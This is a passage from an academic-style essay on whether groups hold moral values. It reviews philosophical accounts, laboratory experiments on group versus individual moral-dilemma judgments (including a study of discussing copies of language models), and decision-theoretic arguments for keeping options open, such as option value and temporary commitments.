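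Flanagan and List also differ more in how they use the word "reducible" than in substance. When List says that corporate attitudes aren't straightforwardly reducible, he means that a group's attitude to a proposition depends on more than its members' attitudes to that proposition. Flanagan calls group attitudes reducible if some rule derives them from members' attitudes. The council's verdict on the shepherd is therefore reducible by Flanagan's standard but not by List's.

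### From beliefs to values

Most of these arguments are about belief. Some philosophers deny that groups have beliefs. They say that groups only accept propositions, which means adopting a policy of treating them as true when deciding what to do. *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (Bright, Dang and Heesen, 2017) reports Brad Wray's argument that beliefs are involuntary and fairly stable, while groups adopt their "beliefs" for practical ends and drop them for irrelevant reasons. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) raises a similar worry about Gilbert's view, since a commitment to do something as a body doesn't sound like belief. Bright and his coauthors add that what a group publishes may differ from what it believes or accepts. They state that every proposition in their own paper has the support of at least two of the three of them. A company's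 code of ethics may have no more support than that among the company's members, and often has less.

The objection is weaker against values that work like goals. People can adopt a goal by deciding to, and a policy of ranking the river above profit in every decision is most of what "group value" means here. Moral judgments are more like beliefs. The owners can decide to treat the dam and farmland as equally good, but on most views of morality, their decision can't make them equally good. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert lists collective valuing alongside collective belief as a good candidate for her analysis, but her analysis fits goal-like values better.

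A harder question is whether a moral value requires feeling. A thermostat has a target temperature, and List grants that it might count as a trivial sort of agent, but nobody thinks it has morals. Gilbert analyses a group's guilt as a judgment that need not involve any felt experience, and Wilkins (2002) questions in *Joint Commitments* whether that analysis is adequate. Members can supply some of the missing feeling, though the guilt is then theirs rather than the group's. Olle Blomberg and Björn Petersson, also in Campbell and Torpman's collection, argue that people who identify strongly with a group can justifiably feel guilt for what it did.

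Concern may not require feeling. Gunnar Björnsson, whose account of group obligations Andrić discusses, describes caring about what is morally at stake as a disposition to pick up relevant information and be moved by it. An organisation can have a very similar disposition. The council could hire an inspector to report on how its leases affect the people downstream, and change the leases when the reports are bad, even when doing so significantly harms its own interests.

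But suppose clerks with no moral views of their own take over the council and follow the charter for their wages, so they go on paying shepherds. Then the shepherd dies, her daughter takes over the flock, and the charter doesn't mention heirs. Nobody on the council can tell whether refusing the daughter would betray the point of the rule, because nobody sees any point in it. It seems wrong to say that this council values fairness to shepherds. If so, a group's moral values depend on some members having moral concern, although those members needn't share the group's verdicts. Ana, Ben and Chloe have such concern, since each of them cares whether the shepherd has a claim, and each accepts two of the three conditions that lead the council to pay her.

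### What fixes a value that nobody holds

If one person guesses that a jar holds 100 beans and another guesses 200, their average guess is 150. Neither of them made that guess, yet their guesses completely determine it. Similarly, no council member holds the council's verdict on the shepherd, yet given the charter, the members' attitudes determine it. So we can't infer that a group has a mind independent of its members just because it holds a view that none of them hold. Nor can we infer, just because the members' attitudes determine the view, that it is only a summary or that the group has no view.

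Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 162*, which reviews Gilbert's later work, asks whether a committee of six has a seventh mind, separate from its members' minds. The committee doesn't need one, because a joint commitment consists in what the six have openly undertaken, even if none of them believes the view they have committed it to.

Members' attitudes determine a group's values more fully in some groups than in others. The charter has force only because the owners accept it, so amending it would change one of their attitudes, though not their moral views about the shepherd. Precedent weakens the connection further, because it makes the attitudes of past members matter as well as those of present ones. Suppose the owners' parents ruled that long use gives people a claim, the parents in the next valley ruled that it doesn't, and both charters make old rulings binding. Today's owners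 in the two valleys could agree about everything, including their respect for whatever their parents decided, and one council would still pay while the other refused.

People outside a group can also affect what it thinks. In a case that Broncano-Berrocal adapts from Brian Epstein, the Chief Justice of the United States asks Justice Kagan to write the Supreme Court's opinion, and Justice Scalia, who has no power to do so, asks Justice Thomas. Kagan and Thomas both publish opinions, but only Kagan's is the Court's, because of rules about who may appoint whom. If outsiders wrote those rules, the justices' attitudes alone don't determine what the Court thinks. List partly allows for this, since he says that corporate attitudes may depend on what members contribute as well as on what they think.

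So even if Buchanan is right that all values come from individuals, an organised group could still have values of its own. If acting steadily on a moral verdict is enough to make it the council's, then some combination of the members' evaluations is the council's morality. It is much more plausible that no such combination is the morality of a crowd, or of humanity as a whole, which has no charter or treasurer. But a collection of people that can't act on a shared ranking can't choose to keep its options open either, so advice to aim at flexibility has to be addressed to its members or to any organised groups within it.

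## Experiments: how groups' moral verdicts differ from their members'

Experimenters can easily put four people in a room and ask them to agree on a moral verdict, though a charter that has been in force for thirty years is hard to study in a laboratory. They usually ask each person privately first, and some ask again afterwards to see whether the members came to believe what they agreed to.

Most of these experiments use dilemmas in which somebody can help more people by breaking a moral rule. Psychologists call approving of breaking the rule "utilitarian" and refusing "deontological". These labels don't always reflect a person's reasons, since someone may refuse to push a man off a bridge to save others only because they fear prison.

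### Alone, together and alone again

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) tested 73 Germans in a Munich laboratory, divided into 16 groups of four or five. Each person read 16 stories in which the main character breaks a moral rule for a larger benefit. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet because the news would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants privately rated how acceptable the character's choice was, from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the stories for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Afterwards, everyone privately rated all 16 stories again.

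The first private ratings of the stories chosen for discussion averaged 3.99, and the groups' agreed ratings averaged 4.25. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.4 times as high when people judged together. The shift is small, but chance alone would rarely produce one this large (p = 0.0007). Afterwards the private ratings returned to their starting level, for the discussed stories as well as the others. The members had agreed to a verdict and then dropped it, rather like Gilbert's poetry readers, who could be jointly committed to an interpretation without any of them believing it.

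The groups' joint ratings stayed fairly close to their members' views. Groups whose members were more approving beforehand also gave more approving joint ratings. The ratings of each group's most approving member averaged 4.76, well above the joint ratings.

Keshmirian and colleagues considered three ways that being in a group might change people's moral verdicts. If people want to look principled in front of others, joint verdicts should be less utilitarian. If discussion supplies better arguments, joint verdicts should be more utilitarian and the change should last. If being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule, the change should disappear once people are alone again. Only the third prediction fits the results, but the researchers had not preregistered it.

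A second experiment tested this with 70 people in 15 groups, who met by video call, judged eight stories and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. Their ratings averaged 3.87 alone, 4.11 together and 4.01 alone again. The rise when people judged together was statistically significant, but the fall afterwards was not, so this experiment is weak evidence that members abandoned the joint verdict.

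Anxiety was lower after the joint stage than after the first, as predicted, but it was lower still after the last stage. This fits the explanation poorly, because people should have approved most when they were calmest. Every group also went through the stages in the same order, so participants may just have relaxed as the task became familiar. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), which includes both experiments, leaves open whether the joint ratings reflected a brief but real change of mind or only a compromise.

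### Consequences, rules and the readiness to approve

Somebody who approves of the journalist's silence may care a lot about the 10,000 jobs, or care little about the duty to report a murder. In dilemmas that call for an act, such as pushing a man off a bridge, someone who approves may also just be readier than other people to act. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities with the CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction), which uses several versions of each dilemma. The action does more good than harm in some versions and more harm than good in others, and a moral rule forbids it in some and supports it in others. People who care about consequences change their answer when the balance of good and harm changes, people who care about norms change it when the rule changes, and people who dislike acting tend to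 say no throughout.

Rokosz and colleagues found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or reluctance to act. This supports the Munich finding but counts against the stress explanation, because groups that were more comfortable breaking rules should have given the rules less weight.

It also seems unlikely that groups are simply doing what one person does by thinking harder. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng and colleagues found that reflecting on their reasons made people more sensitive to norms. Rokosz and colleagues saw a different change in groups.

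Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, reports two preregistered studies that challenge the utilitarian shift itself. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again, rating how morally acceptable and how morally required each of the two options was. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than their members had. They did not move from the deontological option towards the utilitarian one.

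The Munich participants rated only the option that broke a rule. If groups become readier to call anything acceptable, they would have looked more utilitarian in Munich without being so. This probably can't explain the result of Rokosz and colleagues, because in the CNI model a general readiness to approve of actions would appear as less reluctance to act, and they found no difference in that reluctance.

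Germar describes the groups as settling on the least common denominator among their members. Suppose Ana thinks the owners are morally obliged to build the dam and Ben thinks they are obliged not to. They might agree that building it is permissible but not required, which neither of them believed beforehand. Their shared verdict would then leave the choice open, even though neither had argued for that.

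### Groups that became less willing to act

In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 84 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 16 and 99 young adults aged 18 to 26. They took part online in groups of three friends or acquaintances of the same age and gender. In the trolley dilemma, you can pull a lever to send a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. Participants decided alone what they would do, then discussed each dilemma until all three agreed.

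The first two columns of figures below show the percentage who chose to act. The third shows the result majority voting would have produced if people with the same private views had formed random groups of three.

| | Alone | Together | Majority vote in random threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 57% |
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% | 43% |
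| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 15% |

The adolescents' joint decisions did not differ significantly from their private ones and were close to what majority voting predicts. The adults' shift on the trolley problem was not quite significant (p = 0.073), but their shift on the footbridge problem was large. Only one of the 33 adult groups decided to push the man, while majority voting would have led about five to do so. If any member could have vetoed the push, groups of three chosen at random would have pushed about 1% of the time, so the adults behaved more as if each member had a veto than as if the majority decided. The calculation is rough, since friends probably think more alike than people grouped at random.

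The adult groups' reasons for not pushing were often not deontological. Jiang and colleagues classified 16 as blame on the five people for being on the track and ten as concern about legal trouble. Only two were based on a principle such as not causing harm, and four on an equal right to life. Adults who had wanted to act but went along with a group that refused rated the joint decision as more moral than their own earlier one, by more than a point and a half on a seven-point scale. Nobody answered privately again, so the study can't show whether they kept that opinion.

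In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave the trolley dilemma to 119 female undergraduates in Japan. The students first had five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever, and 52.9% said yes. With unlimited time, 43.7% said yes. The students then exchanged opinions for about five minutes in groups of three or four, after which 37.0% said yes.

Each student answered for herself and the groups didn't have to agree on anything, so the last figure is not a group verdict. More than half of the total fall came before anybody had spoken. There was no comparison group that answered three times without a discussion, so some of the remaining fall might have happened anyway.

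The students also rated their agreement with statements about the dilemma. Agreement with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" rose after the discussion, and it predicted refusal at every stage. Agreement with statements about human dignity and rights also rose, but predicted refusal much less consistently. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that many students refused because they didn't want the responsibility, and that "deontological" may be the wrong word for their answers.

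### Why the results conflict

Jiang and colleagues think the wording of the question explains why their adults moved in the opposite direction from the Munich groups. The Munich participants judged what somebody else had done, while the Chinese participants decided what they would do themselves. People who agree to push a man become responsible for it, at least in imagination, whereas people who call the journalist's silence acceptable don't. The reasons the adult groups gave suggest that they were thinking about responsibility. The Japanese students also had to say what they should do. This is the most plausible explanation so far, but testing it would require giving both versions of the question to groups of the same people.

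Whether a group answers on a scale or with a yes or no may also affect its verdict. Four people rating a story from 1 to 7 can settle on a number between their own ratings, but when three people decide whether to push a man, a minority has to give way completely. Yes-or-no decisions can therefore turn a modest majority among individuals into a larger majority among groups, even if nobody changes their mind. The adolescents' figures look like an example of this.

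Culture may also play a part. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that people in Japan take more care not to be disliked because they can less easily replace their relationships, and that doing nothing attracts less blame than pulling a lever. The same could be true of the Chinese adults, but it doesn't explain why Chinese adolescents were so willing to act. In the footbridge dilemma, 55% of them chose to push, against 36% of Italian adolescents in an earlier study cited by Jiang and colleagues. None of these experiments ran the same procedure in two countries. The effects of culture and age are still among the open questions of a Polish project on moral conformity, described on the site of the research funder NCN.

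At least some independent evidence supports a utilitarian shift in ratings. Jiang and colleagues report that Petru Curşeu and colleagues gave ten dilemmas to 221 students in 67 groups and found the groups more utilitarian than their average member. Together, the results suggest that groups often judge differently from their average member, and that the direction of the difference depends on what the experimenter asks them. They don't support the general claim that groups are more utilitarian than individuals.

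### Do members keep the group's view?

Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, found that discussion had a large and immediate effect on private ratings, whereas the Munich participants' private ratings returned to their old average. They put 200 Arabic and Hebrew speakers into groups of four and could analyse 47 of the 50 groups. Participants privately rated ten dilemmas like the trolley problem on an eight-point scale. They then had 140 seconds to discuss each dilemma and agree on a rating before privately rating it again.

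Within a group, the variance of members' private ratings (a measure of their spread) averaged 5.92 before the discussions and fell by 2.50, or about 42%, afterwards. Members' average distance from the agreed rating fell by about half.

These results can both be right, because the Israeli study measured how close members' ratings were to each other and the Munich study measured their average. If Ana rates a choice 2 and Ben rates it 6, and both change to 4 after talking, they now agree, but their average is still 4. The studies also differed in timing. The Israeli participants gave each final rating within 30 seconds, immediately after agreeing on a number, so some may have repeated it to be consistent. The Munich participants discussed all eight stories before rating any again. Germar also found that joint judgments changed later private ones, so it seems more likely than not that some of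 the effect survives the discussion, at least for a short time.

Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory also recorded brain activity with light sensors on the scalp. Members converged slightly more when activity in a region involved in language rose and fell in step across the group. But the model explained less than 6% of the variation in convergence, and the effect appeared in only one of the two signals the researchers analysed.

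Researchers also use before-and-after comparisons to study how people value nature. In deliberative valuation, as the ecological economist Jasper Kenter and colleagues practise it, participants say what an ecosystem is worth to them, discuss it as a group, and then state their values again. Suppose the owners did this for the valley, and after Chloe talked about the animals on the slopes, Ana and Ben both put a higher value on leaving the valley wild. The discussion would have changed what two people value, but an average of the owners' new figures would still be a summary in Quinton's sense, just as an average of the old ones would have been. So a change in stated values after a discussion shows that groups influence their members, which even someone who thinks all values belong to individuals can accept.

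### Copies of a language model

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared individual and joint judgment in six language models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Newer models have since overtaken them. Each model first rated dilemmas alone on a seven-point scale. Then two or three copies of it discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Copies of one model usually disagree little at first, so a shift in their ratings is harder to explain as a compromise, or as a minority giving way, than a shift in people's ratings.

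The groups' ratings were more utilitarian, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.4 times as high across all six models. The shift came from dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as pushing someone, where the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, showed no significant change. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly overall, although GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. Gemma 3 shifted most, with odds about five times as high in groups.

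The researchers then used CNI dilemmas to look for the mechanism. With the models combined, approval rose significantly only for actions that did the most good and broke no rule. Keshmirian and colleagues liken this to the human groups' greater sensitivity to consequences. The evidence for that is weak, because the result is barely significant (p = 0.045) and a group that cared more about consequences should also have approved less of actions that did more harm than good.

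The models also differed from each other. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more approving only where the best outcome required breaking a rule. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more approving of some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which greater concern for outcomes can't explain. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models' groups had "diverse profiles", with less sensitivity to norms in some cases and more impartiality between people in others. The evidence on impartiality is hard to interpret because the paper reports an overall increase, but most estimates for single models have the opposite sign.

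The researchers also found that emotional language in the models' arguments did not explain the shift. Stress is an unlikely cause here, so similar-looking shifts can apparently have different causes in people and in models, and even in two different models. Longer reasoning may account for some of the effect, because the groups produced much more text than the single models did before giving a final rating. Having one copy argue with itself for six rounds would help test this.

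### Which compromise do people think is fair?

In all of these experiments, groups could reach agreement however they liked. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked individuals which outcome a divided community should choose. US adults imagined a local health department considering three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by shortening their journeys to appointments, and then chose the "best compromise".

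The researchers concentrated on cases where two rules disagree. The utilitarian sum adds the groups' benefits, while the Nash product multiplies them. Suppose one proposal saves two groups 101 minutes each and a third group one minute, while another saves all three groups 51 minutes each. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153. The second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201, because a very small benefit to any one group greatly reduces the product.

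When participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. The other 63 matched neither, so some people were probably confused or guessing. When participants had charts to help them, 145 to 165 answers matched the product, depending on the chart, and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Participants also preferred the product's choices to those of a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to those of sums with a penalty for inequality.

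The Nash product would change some of the owners' results. In the example about Harsanyi's theorem, the dam was worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and the values for farmland were reversed. If the mixed plan is worth only 4 to each of them, adding ranks it last, with 8 against 10 for each of the other options, but multiplying ranks it first, with 16 against 0. With the product, there is also no need to match the two owners' scales, because tripling all of Ana's numbers triples every product and leaves their order unchanged.

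But to use this rule, the owners would first have to agree on what counts as getting nothing, which could be as hard as agreeing about the dam. If they decided that even the worst plan was worth 10 to each of them, and added 10 to every number, the dam and farmland would score 200 each and the mixed plan 196.

Moore and colleagues' participants each answered alone, and they were judging benefits to other people rather than combining their own moral views, so their answers aren't a group's verdict. The answers do suggest that people with different interests might agree on a rule more easily than on an outcome. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all found the same rule fair, they would have the kind of starting premise that aggregation needs but can't supply.

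### From a verdict to a value

The footbridge result shows most clearly that a group's verdict need not be the average of its members' earlier views. Nearly a quarter of the adults would have pushed the man, but only one group in 33 would. However, averaging is only one aggregation rule, and if the cautious members effectively had a veto, the group's decision could still depend entirely on what its members thought beforehand. The experiments can exclude particular rules but not easily all of them, especially when people also change their minds while they talk.

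They are even weaker evidence that a group holds a value. The Munich groups existed for one session, had no charter and never acted on their ratings, so once the members dropped the joint verdict, there was no group action left for it to guide. By contrast, the council's officers go on paying the shepherd whatever the owners privately think. Spiegel (2026) draws a related contrast between the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who uses experiments to explain how moral group behaviour arises, and List and Pettit, who defend the reality of group agents by conceptual argument.

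A better experiment would give a group real money and a long series of related cases. The group would keep a record of its decisions, and the experimenter would replace its members one at a time while asking each of them privately what they thought. Suppose that, after all the founders had left, the group still paid people like the shepherd because of its earlier rulings, although no current member thought it owed them anything. That would be good evidence that a verdict can guide a group without any member believing it. It still wouldn't show whether anyone in the group had the concern that a moral value may require.

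## Decision theory: why a divided group might aim at flexibility

The owners' council can reach a verdict about the shepherd by following its charter, but it has none about the valley, where the three rankings form a cycle. Any reason for the council to keep the valley's options open must therefore come from something other than a group morality. Decision theory gives such a reason to a single person who isn't sure what she will want later, but only part of that reason carries over to groups.

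### One person and a menu

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made an early attempt to formalise the idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he calls it "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". A planner with this preference might buy machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner knew which goods people would want.

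Kreps (1979) made the idea precise in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He studied how people rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will later choose. Suppose Ana owned the valley alone and had a year to decide. She might still care most about hardship when she chose, or she might have come to care most about what is in the valley now. The table shows how good the best option on each menu would be in each case.

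| Menu | If she still cares most about hardship | If she comes to care most about what is there now | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wild only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Farmland only | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Dam or wild | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The last column uses Kreps's formula, which takes the value of the best option on a menu under each of a person's possible future tastes and adds these values up: V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s), where x is an option on menu A and s is a possible taste. If Ana knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best item, so combining two menus could never produce one worth more than the better of them. Here "dam or wild" is worth more than either "dam only" or "wild only".

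Kreps proved that the formula fits anyone whose complete and transitive ranking of menus meets two conditions. The first is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes all the original options doesn't either. For example, adding farmland doesn't improve the menu "dam or wild", so it still wouldn't help if the menu also included a fourth plan.

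Farmland is still the best single plan, so Ana should farm if she has to decide today. If she can wait, she can drop the option of farming altogether. So when a decision can wait, it may make sense to give up a good compromise and keep open options that would be poor compromises.

Each number in the table combines how likely a taste is with how much is at stake under it. If Ana thought the change of heart half as likely but twice as important, every entry would stay the same. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates the two by letting people's choice of menu vary with events that anyone can observe. Without such events, we can't tell from Ana's eagerness to keep the valley wild for now whether she expects to change her mind or only dreads being wrong.

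Kreps's formula is about one person. Replacing Ana's two possible tastes with Ana's and Chloe's actual ones would mean adding up across people, which brings back the problem of matching their scales. The formula also rests on the assumption that Ana should care about satisfying whatever taste she ends up with. That is easy to accept about dinner but harder to accept about morals, because Chloe thinks a future in which she has learned to love the reservoir would be a bad one. She has a reason to keep options open for her later self only if she expects that self to judge at least as well as she does now.

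### Why a permanent choice costs extra

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a piece of land if nobody can undo the development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. The model has two periods, and the owner learns at the start of the second how valuable development and preservation are. The owner can then choose between them, but only for land preserved in the first period.

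A common shortcut is to replace the uncertain later benefits with their average and pick whichever plan has the higher average. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have done this. The shortcut undervalues preservation, because someone who preserves the land will choose what to do with it after learning the facts. Choosing the best option in each case always gives an average benefit at least as high as committing to one option in advance. Because this compares only averages, it applies even to people who don't mind risk.

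Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, also concluded that planners who work with averages will make permanent choices too often. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. These results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect also holds for most choices of degree, such as how high to build a dam, though they accept two exceptions they consider unusual.

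In the valley example, suppose the dam is worth 10 if the owners' values a year from now favour it and −6 if they don't, while a wild valley is worth 0. Waiting costs 1, because the dam company charges a fee to keep its offer open and the owners could have done some good with the money. By the end of the year, they will know which values they hold.

At even odds, building now is worth half of 10 minus half of 6, which is 2. If the owners wait, they will build only if their values turn out to favour the dam. They then have an even chance of getting 10 or 0, so waiting is worth 5 minus the fee of 1, which is 4.

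Waiting is therefore worth 2 more than building now. The year's information is worth 3, since owners who waited and learned nothing would build anyway and get 1 instead of 4. Fisher equates the value of the information with the value of being able to postpone, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that they differ. The first is the value of learning if you preserve (here 3), and the second is the net value of preserving when you expect to learn (here 2). The owners should go by the 2, because they have to pay the fee to get the information.

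### Members who disagree about the odds

Now suppose that the members accept these payoffs but disagree about how likely it is that later values will favour the dam.

| Chance that later values favour the dam | Build now | Wait a year | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 8 | 0 |

If the group had to decide today, a member who put the chance at 0.3 would reject the dam and a member who put it at 0.7 would build it. Given the extra year, both prefer to wait, as does everyone whose estimate lies between 0.1 and 5/6. Members with estimates above 5/6 want to build at once, and those with estimates below 0.1 want to drop the project and save the fee.

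This agreement is sturdier than Ana and Ben's agreement on the lease that depended on a survey. They would both have rejected that lease if they had averaged their beliefs, whereas waiting is still best at any average of 0.3 and 0.7. So Mongin's complaint about spurious unanimity has much less force here, even though the members' beliefs conflict.

The agreement depends on the fee. If it rose above 1.8, the member at 0.7 would rather build now, and above 3.75 nobody would want to wait, whatever their estimate. The agreement also depends on how likely the members are to learn the answer during the year. If they would otherwise choose on their present estimates, the chance of settling the matter has to be more than five in nine for both to want to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says more generally that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce people's ignorance. The forum post *Adding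 important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* allows one other reason to delay, that the action itself may become more beneficial later.

Option value can count against Chloe too, because a permanent ban on building in the valley would also be a commitment. If the company kept its offer open for free, everybody would estimate waiting to be at least as good as a ban, since the owners could still leave the valley wild at the end of the year.

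The dam would be permanent, but so would any deaths if the towns flooded during the year. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy, where it may be impossible to recover money spent on cutting emissions, or to undo the climate damage from not spending it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. So a group has to compare what each choice would close off, rather than just call one option reversible and choose it.

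In practice, the benefit of waiting may also matter less than how much value we place on what is at stake. The OECD cites an estimate for Costa Rica's tropical forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than the value placed on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Members who are sure

In the original case, Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about what matters, not about odds. Suppose Ana counts the dam as worth 10 and Chloe counts it as worth −6, whatever values people hold next year. If they wait and the later decision is equally likely to go either way, Ana can expect 4 and Chloe −4 after the fee. Both would be better off tossing a coin today, because Ana could then expect 5 and Chloe −3.

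For people who are certain of their values and won't learn anything relevant, waiting only adds delay and expense and leaves the result to chance. One of them may still want to wait as a tactic. If Ben were about to change sides and vote for the dam, Chloe would happily pay the fee to wait, but Ana would want to vote immediately.

So disagreement can support flexibility by creating the doubt that makes waiting worthwhile, but it doesn't support flexibility by itself. A single undecided owner would have as much reason to wait as three owners with different estimates. If Ana starts out 90% sure that later values will favour the dam, and takes Ben and Chloe's opposition seriously enough to drop to 75%, she switches from building now to waiting. She has no reason to lower her confidence if she thinks they are worse than she is at judging moral questions.

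A group might instead adopt flexibility as a rule for cases it can't rank. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies a person who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Given some standard conditions on choices between menus of options, such a person will always favour larger menus if they are even slightly indecisive. A council that ranked one plan above another only when all three owners did would resemble this person, and it would need no probabilities. But the council could never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. The relief fund that kept reversing its plans could not sign the binding contract it needed. That makes the rule look too strong, at least for groups that can't trust themselves to stick to a plan.

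### Reform, many utopias and what to leave behind

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a political argument for revisable choices in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper's utopian planner draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and judges every measure by whether it brings that society closer. His piecemeal reformer looks for the worst evils of the day and changes one institution at a time. Popper thought people agree more easily about which things are terrible than about what would be ideal. He also worried that a blueprint would take so long to carry out that the people who finished it might no longer share the ideals of those who started. If everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, so the planners learn little from their mistakes.

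The owners in the dam calculation learn by waiting, but they could instead learn by acting, as Popper's reformer does. They could build levees for the towns or put a small turbine on a side stream, and see how much hardship was left. This would meet Ana's complaint better than waiting would, because it would help people now. It wouldn't help the owners much in deciding about the dam itself, because they can't test a dam by building half of it.

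In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposes keeping options open across places rather than over time. He argues that people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of any kind, as long as nobody forces theirs on others. He doubts that anyone could design the best community from scratch, so he relies on people trying out many kinds and abandoning the ones that disappoint them.

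With three similar valleys, the owners could dam one, farm one and leave one wild. This would work well if each owner cared only about the valley they lived in. But Chloe objects to drowning any valley, and people's moral rankings often extend to places where they don't live. Nozick's framework also can't be completely flexible. Communities can be as strict as they like only because a fixed rule lets people leave them.

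In a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, the economist Robert Solow argued that the present generation owes later ones the capacity to live as well as we do. He said it can't owe them every particular forest or ore deposit, partly because we don't know what they will want. On his view, a society may use up a resource if it leaves enough in its place, such as equipment, knowledge or other resources. Solow made exceptions for a few irreplaceable things that people value for their own sake, such as famous landscapes.

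On this view, the owners could build the dam and still do their duty to later generations by investing enough of the income. So leaving people a general capacity can require quite different choices from leaving them a particular set of options. Chloe would reply that no investment replaces the animals on the valley floor. Solow could treat the valley as one of his exceptions, but the owners would then have to agree on what counts as an exception, and much of their existing disagreement is about that.

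### Temporary commitments and lasting disagreement

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He thinks we should act as if we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". His concrete suggestions, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, include delaying large-scale claims to resources in space, preventing autocrats from using advanced AI to entrench themselves, and slowing any period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

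Another suggestion is to make commitments explicitly temporary. A major new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorised it. The essay quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". It also cites Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. According to the essay, the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

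The same device could help the owners agree on farming. Ana and Chloe might accept a 20-year farming lease that ends unless all three renew it, because either of them could end it after 20 years by refusing to renew. A lease like this wouldn't help with the dam, because the valley would still be under water when it ran out.

Keeping one option open can close another. Forethought says that a country well ahead in AI could slow down more easily, but warns that such a lead might end with one extremely powerful entity in charge. Another forum post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that space treaties made now could be worse than those people might later write with the help of far more capable AI. Giving the treaties an expiry date partly answers this objection, but a treaty can shape what people want by the time it expires.

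MacAskill's case depends on later people being better judges. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein summarises an earlier book by MacAskill as arguing that we shouldn't impose our values on future generations, because they may disagree with us and will probably have more insight. Chloe needed the same assumption before she could defer to her later self.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* for revisable arrangements without assuming that moral views will converge. They criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They name Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal that relies on this axiom. They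 compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

Leibo and colleagues take their title from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, and people can accept these while disagreeing about what matters. They want AI systems to follow the norms of the community they work in rather than one ethics for everybody. They also want authority to have many centres and norms to be continually revised.

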